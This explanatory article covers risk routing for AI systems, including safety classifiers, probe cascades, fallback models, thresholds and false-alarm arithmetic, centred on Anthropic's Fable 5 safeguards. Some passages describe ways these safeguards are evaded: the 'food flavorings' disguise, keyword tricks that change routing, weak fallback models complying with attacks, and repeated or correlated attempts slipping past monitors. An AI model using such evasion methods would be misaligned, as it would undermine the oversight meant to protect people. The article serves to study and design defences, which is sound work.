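# How Reliably Can an AI Agent Sort Requests by Risk Within One Conversation?

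## What it means to route requests by risk

In risk routing, software checks each request to an AI system for risk, and the result determines how much oversight the request gets. Most requests get an ordinary answer. Others go to a different model, wait for a person's approval, or get no answer. Developers use it in chatbots and in AI agents, which take actions as well as write text.

An agent that can edit a small company's software might get three very different requests in one conversation. The user asks for a lentil soup recipe, then pastes in blood test results and asks what a raised liver enzyme means, then asks the agent to change how the payment system calculates refunds and put the change live. A bad recipe would spoil a dinner, but misreading the blood test could keep someone away from a doctor. If the refund change is wrong, the company could pay the wrong amount to every customer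 who returns something until someone notices.

Any single level of oversight fits this conversation badly. Checking nothing is fine for the soup, but it lets the refund code go live unread. If a person has to approve every step, the approvals soon become a weak check. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Users accepted 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also put 1,053 paid testers through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its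 own product, and the testers had less to lose than the owner of a real payment system. But low stakes don't explain why the testers got worse as the session went on, from about 17% caught early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Giving every request to the most cautious model available would also lead to more refusals of harmless requests, such as the one from the user with the blood test. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, compared 44 models on safety tests and found that the least harmful one refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

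### Requests, classes and consequences

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed. In practice, an agent is usually a language model that can run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages.

A request is either one user message or one action the agent proposes, depending on which the system has to judge. The refund message is a single request when it arrives, then leads to many more as the agent reads files, edits code and tries to deploy it. The system may also judge material outside the message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks on Claude Fable models cover memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

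A risk class is a category of request, such as offensive cybersecurity or everyday health questions, that has its own oversight. The router is the component that assigns a request to a class and triggers the oversight for that class. It may contain several safety classifiers, which are automated systems that determine, separately from the main model's answer, whether content falls in a restricted class.

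What follows can take several forms, and one product may use more than one of them:

- The system answers normally.
- The request goes to another model, usually a less capable one. This is a fallback. Fable models fall back in this way on offensive cybersecurity and much of biology.
- The system blocks the request. Anthropic does this, with no fallback, when someone tries to extract a Fable model's reasoning.
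- The agent pauses until a person approves. Amazon's cloud division suggests in AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that agents read data freely, get one reviewer's approval for low-risk changes, and face stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders.
- The request goes through, or meets a refusal, and the operator logs it more closely. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, give the example of a company that records every attempt to get help with harassment, so that its security team can look into repeat abusers.

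A router can also delay an answer so that an additional automated check can run. OpenAI introduced such a check for some cybersecurity and biology requests to its GPT-5.6 models. If an account sent many requests that looked risky, the check could apply to everything it sent for a while, including harmless requests such as one for a recipe.

### Topic, action and intent

A router may sort requests by topic, by how much harm the resulting action would probably do, or by the user's goal. Products often combine these criteria, but each requires different information.

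The topic is the easiest to identify because it is in the words. A classifier can tell from "liver enzyme" alone that a message is about health. But topic predicts harm poorly. The instructions for a safety classifier in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) distinguish prompts about a sensitive subject, which are usually safe, from prompts that promote or enable it. Anthropic ignored this distinction when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which grouped questions about lab results and symptoms with questions about dangerous pathogens. The company redrew the boundary in August 2026, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own testing, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

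Judging the likely harm of an action requires facts from outside the message. Claude Code's classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside the user's environment. Whether an action fits that description can depend on its target. Sending code to a repository, for example, is routine if the repository is the team's own but a leak if it is public. Anthropic had the system look up the destination before the command runs. The risk of the refund change similarly depends on whether the edit touches a test copy or the live system, and whether someone can reverse it. A system with the right access can often find this out, and fixed rules can settle many cases without any judgement of language.

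A system can't look up a user's intent. It has only the text, which the user chooses. In biology, the innocent and harmful versions of a task may share the same laboratory steps. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of work on isolated snake venom toxins. Anthropic points out that sophisticated actors exploit this overlap by disguising dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Honest users' intent is also hard to judge because they rarely explain themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the action classifier may let risky actions through when the user's intent is ambiguous.

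In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) isolated intent by writing 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a malicious and a dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful ends) version of the same task. They scored models on mean safety, the share of all answers that are safe, and triplet safety, the share of sets in which all three answers are safe. A model that fails on exactly one version in every set scores 67% on mean safety and zero on triplet safety. Triplet safety was consistently lower, and models with similar mean safety differed a good deal on it. Both scores measure how models answer, so a router might do better or worse. The tests are also easier than real attacks in one respect, because the malicious prompts make their purpose visible, which a careful attacker would avoid.

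People also struggle to judge intent, more so in some harm categories than others. Berlin and Swanda gave three human raters a long written definition of each category and asked whether conversations from a standard safety benchmark showed harmful intent. The raters were not unanimous on 23 of every 1,000 conversations for hate speech, 43 for harassment and 301 for non-violent crime. Three leading language models given the same definitions disagreed less in every category, including 84 per 1,000 for non-violent crime. Some of the human disagreement was about category boundaries, as raters sometimes placed cases in a neighbouring category such as financial harm. A router faces this problem as well as the separate one of judging intent, and it cannot be more consistent than the labels that define its classes.

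### Routing by cost came first

The word "router" comes from work on reducing the cost of running large language models, rather than on sorting requests by risk. Many queries don't need a large model. In 2024 a system called Hybrid LLM predicted how difficult a query was and sent the easy ones to a smaller model, and many others followed, as *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) recounts. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a survey by Moslem and Kelleher (2026), separates model routing, which picks one model from the query, from model cascading, which tries a small model first and moves to a larger one only if the answer looks inadequate.

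The goal in both cases is to balance quality against cost. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) express this as choosing the router *R* that maximises λ*Q*(*R*) − *C*(*R*), where *Q* is the quality of the responses, *C* is their cost and λ is the weight given to quality. The formula has no term for harm. A one-line edit to the refund code could be ruinous even though it is a much easier request than a difficult geometry proof, which would harm nobody.

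In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose including the expected damage from failures in the expected cost of a request. To the price of computing, retries and human review, they add the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by the damage it does. Suppose the agent gets a recipe wrong 5% of the time, at a cost of 10 cents, and a payment change wrong 0.1% of the time, at a cost of $50,000. The expected loss is half a cent for the recipe and $50 for the payment change, which is ten thousand times more even though the error is fifty times less likely. For harms that nobody can sensibly price, such as a severe clinical error, Abbas and colleagues cap the probability and leave the harm out of the sum, so that savings cannot offset it. *How Often Should a Recommender Call an LLM?* (2026) likewise argues that earlier routing research considered the difficulty of requests but not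 the consequences of getting them wrong.

A router designed to cut costs can make a system less safe. Kassem and colleagues tested one that chose between GPT-4o and the much weaker Mistral-7B. It sent only 4% of a set of plainly harmful prompts to GPT-4o, which refused such prompts. The rest went to Mistral-7B, which complied with every attack they tried. The models are old now and routers vary (a commercial one sent 69% of the harmful prompts to its stronger model), but the same problem can arise with other models because a harmful request can look easy to answer. The experiments also showed that these routers relied heavily on topic. They sent trivial arithmetic to the strong model because it was mathematics, and when the experimenters added mathematical or coding keywords to unrelated queries, the routing decision changed 98% of the time on average.

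### Counting the errors

Take 100 requests, 10 of which belong to a restricted class, and a router that flags 17 of them. The numbers are invented.

| | In the restricted class | Outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 (false alarms) | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 (misses) | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A false alarm is a flagged request from outside the restricted class, and a miss is a restricted request that gets through. Recall is the share of restricted requests that the router flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are restricted, here 8 of 17, or 47%, so more than half of the flagged requests are false alarms. The base rate is the share of all requests that are restricted, here 10%. It is usually far lower in real traffic, which lowers precision.

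These figures depend on how the developer defines the restricted class. Anthropic counts dual-use virology as restricted for Fable models, so when an honest vaccine researcher is routed to a weaker model, that appears in the table as a correct flag. A low false-alarm rate therefore doesn't show that legitimate users are rarely flagged. Anthropic also keeps a safety margin, flagging some content that is very probably benign so that it misses less restricted content. Flags in that margin count as false alarms, so some false alarms are deliberate.

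### Routing down and routing up

A fallback routes flagged requests down to a less capable model, which provides protection because that model can do less. If a dangerous request isn't flagged, a malicious user gets the strongest available help, and Anthropic judges that in biology the result could be catastrophic. A false alarm gives an honest user a poorer answer. Routing down also assumes that the weaker model will be less helpful for harmful requests, but Mistral-7B was much easier to misuse than GPT-4o despite being less capable.

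Routing up sends a request to a more careful model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced in September that ChatGPT would pass conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. If the system misses such a conversation, a person in crisis gets a hastier answer. A false alarm only makes someone wait and overrides their choice of model, so a developer can flag on weaker evidence than it would need for routing down. In a crisis, though, waiting is also a drawback. By October, OpenAI (2025) was instead sending these conversations to the faster GPT-5 Instant when the user had chosen automatic selection or a non-reasoning model.

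How long a switch lasts also matters. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that its safety routing worked message by message and that the change of model was temporary. After a fallback from a Fable model, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the blood test sets off a false alarm with a Fable model, the weaker model may also handle the refund code, the most consequential request in the conversation.

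### Reliable for which class, against whom, and for how long?

A single reliability figure for a router would hide most of the variation between kinds of request. Hate speech has tighter boundaries than non-violent crime, so a router's accuracy on one is weak evidence of its accuracy on the other. Someone seeking a weapon also has a strong reason to disguise the request, unlike the person asking about a blood test, so a router that sorts the blood test messages well may fail badly on the weapon requests.

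Conversation length also matters, because a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something else after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that those signs may appear in a separate, earlier chat. The question for the evidence is therefore how reliably a router sorts requests of a given class, from a given kind of user, over a conversation of a given length.

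## How a router reaches its decision

Anthropic has published enough about Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, for us to follow a request through the model's router. Suppose the user with the payment system now asks for a working exploit against the refund page, meaning code that uses a flaw in the page to break in. The user wants to convince a colleague that the page is unsafe. The reason may be honest, but the request is still for offensive cybersecurity work, which Fable 5 passes to a weaker model.

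### One request through Claude Fable 5

As Fable 5 processes the message, it produces activations, the intermediate numbers from which it computes its next word. A small classifier called a probe uses these numbers to screen all traffic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, anything the probe flags as suspicious goes to a second classifier, a separate language model that Anthropic trained for the job. The system combines the outputs of both classifiers to determine whether to block the conversation.

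Anthropic has published the formula for an earlier model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a router for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that computes

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Each *z* is a logit, a raw score that is higher when the exchange appears more harmful. Suppose the system blocks anything above zero, and the exploit request gets 2 from the probe and −1 from the classifier. The total is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, so the system blocks it. If the classifier had returned −3, the total would have been −0.25 and the system would have allowed the request. Fable 5's weights may differ.

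In the Sonnet system, the classifier scores the prompt first and then the response as the model writes it, a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so it can block a reply halfway through or well into a long task. Anthropic tested this on ExploitBench, in which an agent tries to build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but on average only after 27 turns. Anthropic also reports that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on its cyber evaluations, so the early turns may have been mostly preparation.

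### Four classes, and what happens after a flag

At launch, Fable 5's new classifiers covered four classes:

- Cybersecurity, which included writing exploits and other parts of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving from one machine to another inside a network. Dual-use work counted too.
- Biology and chemistry, where most requests of any kind set off the classifier.
- Distillation, meaning large-scale attempts to extract the model's abilities in order to train a competing model.
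- Frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train the largest language models or designing the chips they run on. Most AI research fell outside this class.

Anthropic's reason for the first two was that the model could give attackers real help. For the fourth, it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Unlike the others, this class did not trigger a fallback at first, but Anthropic changed that two days after launch. Anthropic also uses a separate, older and narrower set of classifiers on all its recent frontier models to block harmful chemical and biological requests.

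The refund change from the earlier conversation is ordinary software work and falls into none of these classes, so it shouldn't trigger Fable's router, even though it is the request most likely to cost the company money. The router is designed to detect misuse by the user. Catching a careless change to a live system requires a different check, such as the action classifier in Claude Code.

Anthropic's products handle flagged requests in different ways. The web, desktop and mobile apps automatically send the request to the most recent Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) and notify the user. Developers who connect their own software to the model through the API get a refusal by default, labeled with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". They can write code to retry the request on another model or have Anthropic's servers do it. Some other Anthropic products always switch to another model,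 and customers can't change that.

This leaves much of the routing to developers, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*. No account-wide setting turns the fallback on, so developers have to request it in every call to the model. Features such as retry buttons often build their own calls and can leave it out. Sending a flagged request to Fable 5 again produces another refusal, because the flagged text is still in the conversation. When several agents share a job, only the one that received the refusal moves from Fable 5 to Opus.

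If the block comes partway through an answer and the developer has turned on the fallback, the API keeps what Fable 5 has already written and Opus continues from there. One answer can therefore come from two models, and the user keeps any text they received before the flag.

### Teaching a classifier where the boundary is

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the classifier should allow and block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, a group that includes nerve agents. Anthropic uses the rules to generate synthetic examples for training the classifier. These examples can cover requests that rarely turn up in real traffic, but any mistake in the rules carries over into them.

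To train Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic started with exchanges that broke the rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then ran automated red-teamers, programs that attack the system to find its weaknesses, and added their attacks to the training data over several rounds. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because it expects widespread abuse to take that form.

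Anthropic revised its biology classifier in a similar way in August 2026. It rewrote the constitution to exempt benign uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

Training a probe is also difficult because the labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token, before the rest of the text is available. Suppose two conversations open with the same question about how websites store passwords, then one continues with a classroom explanation and the other with an attack. Ordinary training would give the probe the same opening twice, once labelled harmless and once labelled harmful, and push its estimate for that opening towards 50%.

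Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that a single odd word could not set off a flag. They also gave each position *t* in the text its own weight in the training error:

*w*(*t*) = exp(*z̄*(*t*)/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄*(*t′*)/τ)

Here *z̄*(*t*) is the averaged score at that position, the sum runs over all positions, and τ, which is set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. A position with a score of 3 therefore counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe is barely penalized for scoring the shared opening as harmless, and training concentrates on the part where the attack appears. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation also gets a large weight, which is useful because one flag blocks everything that follows it.

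### What the checking costs

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first generation of these classifiers, which used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's output. A prototype refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but Anthropic later reported that it required 23.7% more computation.

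The output classifier missed some attacks because it checked responses without the prompt. Attackers instructed the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", and without that instruction the answer looked innocent. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both the prompt classifier and the output classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the response together with the prompt. This made attacks harder but used 50% more compute, since a larger model now had to process every response. They then built two cascades to reduce the compute needed.

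| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the first cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the larger one, but it processed every exchange, while the larger one processed only about 10%. If the larger classifier's cost per exchange is 1 unit, the cascade averaged 0.43 units per exchange, of which the small classifier accounted for 0.33, or 77%. Part of the saving came from moving to a newer, better-optimised second-stage classifier, which by itself cut the cost to a third.

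Replacing the small classifier with a probe removes most of the computation needed for screening, because the probe reuses activations that the main model already computes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations. In the final design, the probe escalated around 5.5% of traffic, and Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add roughly 1% more computation if it guarded Claude Opus 4.

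The refusal rates are harder to interpret. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the first-generation design for comparison, it refused 0.073% of production queries, and the drop from that rate to 0.05% is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the cascade before it. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, including any it was right to flag, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. These classifiers covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas Fable 5's launch classifiers covered most of biology and much of cybersecurity.

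Using both a probe and a text classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores matched those of a text classifier less closely than two text classifiers matched each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did. That would be a serious fault if it could block requests alone, but as a first stage it only causes some unnecessary second checks.

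### The threshold and the safety margin

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which that score triggers an action. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. A cascade has two thresholds, which can serve different aims. For their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to limit misses, so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from internal attack testing. They set the second to limit refusals, so that the larger classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

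A diagram that Anthropic published with the August biology update illustrates the choice for Fable 5. Requests run from clearly benign on the left, through very probably benign and dual-use, to clearly harmful on the right. A vertical line marks the classifier's boundary, and everything to the right of it goes to the weaker model. The safety margin is the band between the line and the dual-use content. The line was far to the left at launch, which left a wide margin, and the August update narrowed the margin by moving the line to the right.

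The question about a raised liver enzyme probably falls between the two lines, so it would have gone to Opus in June, but since August Fable 5 should usually answer it. A vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus falls to the right of both lines and still goes to the weaker model, which by August was Opus 5. Anthropic accepted the wide margin at launch because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

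A real classifier will sometimes score a harmless question higher than a dual-use one, and then no threshold puts both on the correct side. The diagram omits this problem because it shows every request in the correct order. Raising the threshold without retraining the classifier would have let more restricted requests through along with the questions about blood tests. Retraining can change the order by lowering the score for lab results while keeping it high for virology. Anthropic's 85% cut in biology fallbacks is good evidence that scores for benign questions fell. The company didn't publish a matching figure for misses, so it is harder to tell whether scores for dual-use research stayed high.

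Later versions have kept the basic arrangement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, describes one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirmed that Fable still had strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while approved organisations could apply to use Mythos. The boundaries within the cybersecurity and biology classes are easier to change than the design. Anthropic moved the biology boundary within two months of launch, so the June settings are a poor guide to what Fable 5.2 flags.

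### Other ways to build the classifier

Developers can also build routers from other parts, which differ in the information they use and in how much they cost to run.

| Design | Input | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | The text of the message | Very low | Whether a request on a sensitive topic is harmful |
| Probe | The main model's activations | Almost nothing extra | Anything the activations don't represent; it also needs access to the model's internals |
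| Trained text classifier | The prompt, the response or both | One run of a small or medium model | Text it doesn't receive, and kinds of request missing from its training |
| Language model as judge | The conversation and a set of written rules | One run of a large model | Facts outside the conversation, and gaps in the rules |
| Learned cascade | A small classifier's internal state | A small model always, a larger one sometimes | Errors that leave no trace in the small classifier's state |

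Some routers combine several of these. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage filters by topic, while their own first stage screens for jailbreak attempts.

A judge and a trained classifier may both be language models, but a judge receives its rules as instructions with each request. The models in Berlin and Swanda's study, for example, were given long category definitions. The developer can change a judge's policy by editing a document. A trained classifier learns its rules from examples, so a change like the one Anthropic made in August requires new data and another round of training. But a fairly small model can be trained to do the job, which matters when it has to check millions of conversations.

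Small classifiers make mistakes that larger ones avoid. Llama-Guard-3-1B, a Meta safety classifier with about a billion parameters, flagged an answer about the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The 8-billion-parameter version correctly passed it. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such cases so that the larger model would run only where it was likely to help.

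The researchers ran a small and a large classifier on labelled examples and marked each example 1 if only the large classifier was right, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a small neural network to predict that mark from the small classifier's internal state. Examples marked 1 were rare, so they had a language model write seven paraphrases of each training example to provide more of them.

Lee and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The invented router that flagged 17 requests out of 100 would score 0.59. On one benchmark, the small classifier scored 0.67 and the large one 0.71. A perfect router would switch to the large classifier exactly when the small one was wrong and the large one was right. It would have scored 0.81 while using the large classifier for 5.3% of examples. It could beat the large classifier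 because the small one is sometimes right where the large one is wrong.

SafeRoute's router fell well short of perfect, with an average F1 score of 0.50 across six benchmarks for picking out the cases that needed the large classifier. The best simpler method tested, which escalates whenever the small classifier is unsure, scored 0.35. SafeRoute escalated about 20% of examples and came close to the large classifier's overall accuracy. Uncertainty is a weaker guide because it shows only that the small classifier may be wrong. The large one may be wrong too, in which case escalating uses more compute without correcting the error.

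Lee and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a router's mistakes can cost:

*R*(adaptive) ≤ *R*(perfect) + *M* × √*p*

*R* is the average prediction error of the whole system, *p* is the probability that the router picks the wrong classifier, and *M* measures how far apart the two classifiers' errors typically are. The guarantee improves slowly because of the square root, so cutting *p* from 4% to 1% only halves the last term.

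SafeRoute can escalate a request that its small classifier labels safe, if the request resembles others that the classifier got wrong. Anthropic's probe escalates only exchanges that look harmful, so a harmful request with a low score gets no second check unless the score rises later in the exchange. SafeRoute still depends on the small classifier's internal representations. When Lee and colleagues used a separate text encoder instead, the router overfitted badly, learning its training examples but doing poorly on new ones. In early experiments, they also gave the router the large classifier's internal state. This improved the router's accuracy but made the system slower than running the large classifier on every request.

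## What the arithmetic of errors implies

When restricted requests are rare, a router with very low error rates can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 (1 in 10,000) belong to a restricted class. A router with 99% recall flags 99 of the 100. If it also flags 0.5% of the other requests, it raises about 5,000 false alarms. Only 99 of its roughly 5,100 flags are correct, so its precision is 1.9%.

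With π for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate (the share of unrestricted requests that the router flags), the general formula is

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

The table gives the result at 99% recall.

| Base rate | *f* = 0.5% | *f* = 0.05% | *f* = 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 67% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 66% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9% | 17% | 66% |
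| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 17% |

Making restricted requests ten times rarer lowers precision about as much as making false alarms ten times more common. Better recall hardly helps, since even perfect recall in the original example would raise precision only from 1.94% to 1.96%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, and concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

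Rearranging the formula gives the accuracy needed for a target precision *P*:

*r*/*f* ≥ [(1 − π)/π] × [*P*/(1 − *P*)]

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) derives this bound for tools that predict violent reoffending. For half the flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%, a tool must be 99 times as likely to flag a dangerous case as a harmless one. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it must be 9,999 times as likely, so a router with 99% recall could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless requests.

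Base rates this low do occur. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thinking. False alarms can easily distort such estimates. A detector with a 0.5% false-alarm rate would flag 51 times as many messages as actually showed signs of psychosis or mania, so the number of flags would be a poor estimate of the number of real cases.

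Precision looks better on benchmarks than in real traffic because benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of restricted requests. On a test set that was half restricted, the router with 1.9% precision would have 99.5% precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, therefore recalculates precision at a realistic base rate. A published flag rate also limits how high precision can be. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05% of queries. If 1 query in 10,000 was restricted, at most a fifth of those flags could have been correct, even with perfect recall.

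How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged request. In the million-request example, 99.5% of harmless requests go through normally, and if flagged requests go to a fallback, the other 0.5% get a somewhat weaker answer. But a security team reading the flags would find about 50 false alarms for every real case, and a company that closed accounts after one flag would mostly close those of honest users.

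### Errors over a whole session

Each request in a long session is another chance for a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* harmless requests is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the false-alarm rate *f* is 0.1%, a conversation with 50 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm. At the same rate, an agent that takes 500 actions, each judged separately, would set off at least one false alarm in 39% of sessions.

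A false alarm does more harm when the fallback lasts for the rest of the conversation. In the 50-request session, a router that switched models for one message at a time would send 0.1% of harmless requests to the weaker model. If the first false alarm also moved every later request there, the share would be 2.5%.

Real errors are not independent, because false alarms depend heavily on the subject and people tend to stay with one subject. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks.

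Suppose 1% of users work on a sensitive subject, such as computer security or virology, and get a false alarm on 10% of their requests, while everyone else gets none. The average is still 0.1% per request. Only about 1% of 50-request sessions now contain a false alarm, compared with 4.9% when the errors were independent. But a user working on the sensitive subject has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one false alarm in a session.

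An attack that needs several restricted requests is more likely to succeed completely if the router's misses are correlated. Suppose an attack takes five restricted requests and the router's recall is 90%. If misses are independent, all five get through in one attack in 100,000. If the router instead misses every request that uses one disguise and catches all others, and 10% of attackers use that disguise throughout, recall per request is still 90%, but one attack in ten succeeds completely.

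An attacker who needs only one answer can also keep trying. At 99% recall, an agent has a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 independent attempts.

### When a miss at the first stage is final

A cascade reduces false alarms by requiring two classifiers to agree, but any restricted request the first one misses never reaches the second. In this example, the first stage escalates 5.5% of the same million requests, the share that the probe escalated in Cunningham and colleagues' final system. The other numbers are invented. If the first stage has 95% recall, it escalates 95 of the 100 restricted requests along with about 54,900 harmless ones. If the second stage flags 95% of the restricted requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, the cascade catches about 90 restricted requests and raises 549 false alarms.

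The first stage has raised the base rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 580, so precision is now 14% even though the second stage misjudges 1% of the harmless requests it receives. The tradeoff is that the system misses ten restricted requests. Five of these are lost at the first stage, so improving the second stage cannot recover them.

The second stage can also discard real cases. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested pipelines in which detectors pass security alerts to a language model for a final decision. In one group of designs, the model kept false alarms low by dismissing real attacks, which lowered recall from 0.53 to between 0.30 and 0.41. In a better design, the earlier stages gave the model fewer false alarms and more of the evidence about each attack. Gemini 4 then dismissed none of the attacks those stages had found and removed 56–75% of the remaining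 false alarms. How many real cases the second stage discards therefore depends a good deal on what the first stage passes on.

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds on the same probe. Requests with low scores go through, those with high scores count as attacks, and only the middle band goes to a language model. The language model therefore can't correct the probe when it gives an attack a low score or a harmless request a high one. With about 8% of requests in the middle band, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

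### Choosing a threshold by cost

Let *p* be the probability that a request is restricted, given everything the classifier has received. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Answering normally has an expected cost of *pM*, and flagging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, if a correct flag costs nothing. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the router should flag any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being restricted. Most requests near that threshold are harmless, so a sensible threshold can produce low precision. The router with 1.9% precision is worth running if a miss is more than about 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

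A classifier's raw score is rarely the right *p*. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of restricted and harmless examples, and it scores a request at 99%. If only 1 in 10,000 real requests is restricted, the corrected probability is about 1%. For the cost rule to be valid, the developer has to make that correction or choose the threshold on data with realistic proportions.

The rule also shows why one threshold cannot serve every risk class. These costs are invented:

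| Risk class | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Work on dangerous pathogens | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| Code for breaking into systems | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Harassing messages | 20 | 4.8% |

A threshold of 0.1% would be right for break-in code. But an agent that used it for every request would flag a message with a 1% chance of being harassment, even though the expected harm is only a fifth of the harm from a false alarm. It would also answer a pathogen request with a 0.05% chance of being restricted, even though the expected harm equals that of 50 false alarms.

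Thresholds depend on the available responses as well as the class of request, so one class can need two thresholds. Suppose answering a restricted request does 1,000 units of harm, falling back to a weaker model reduces that to 100 because the model gives less help, and blocking reduces it to zero. For an honest user, a fallback does 1 unit of harm and a block does 10. To minimize expected harm, the agent should then answer normally when the probability that a request is restricted is below 0.11%, fall back between 0.11% and 8.3%, and block above that.

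Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms for ordinary traffic, 5 on misses, and 2 on false alarms for harmless security questions. These weights apply to rates, and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, so a single miss still counts more than a single false alarm on ordinary traffic. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, the miss counts about 1,000 times as much. The low weight on security questions is a deliberate safety margin, and security professionals get most of the extra false alarms it allows.

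### A guarantee from calibration

A threshold that performs well on test data can do worse in use, partly because the test result was lucky. Conformal calibration, a family of statistical methods, allows for this luck. The developer sets aside labelled examples, measures errors on them, and picks a threshold that leaves enough margin for chance error.

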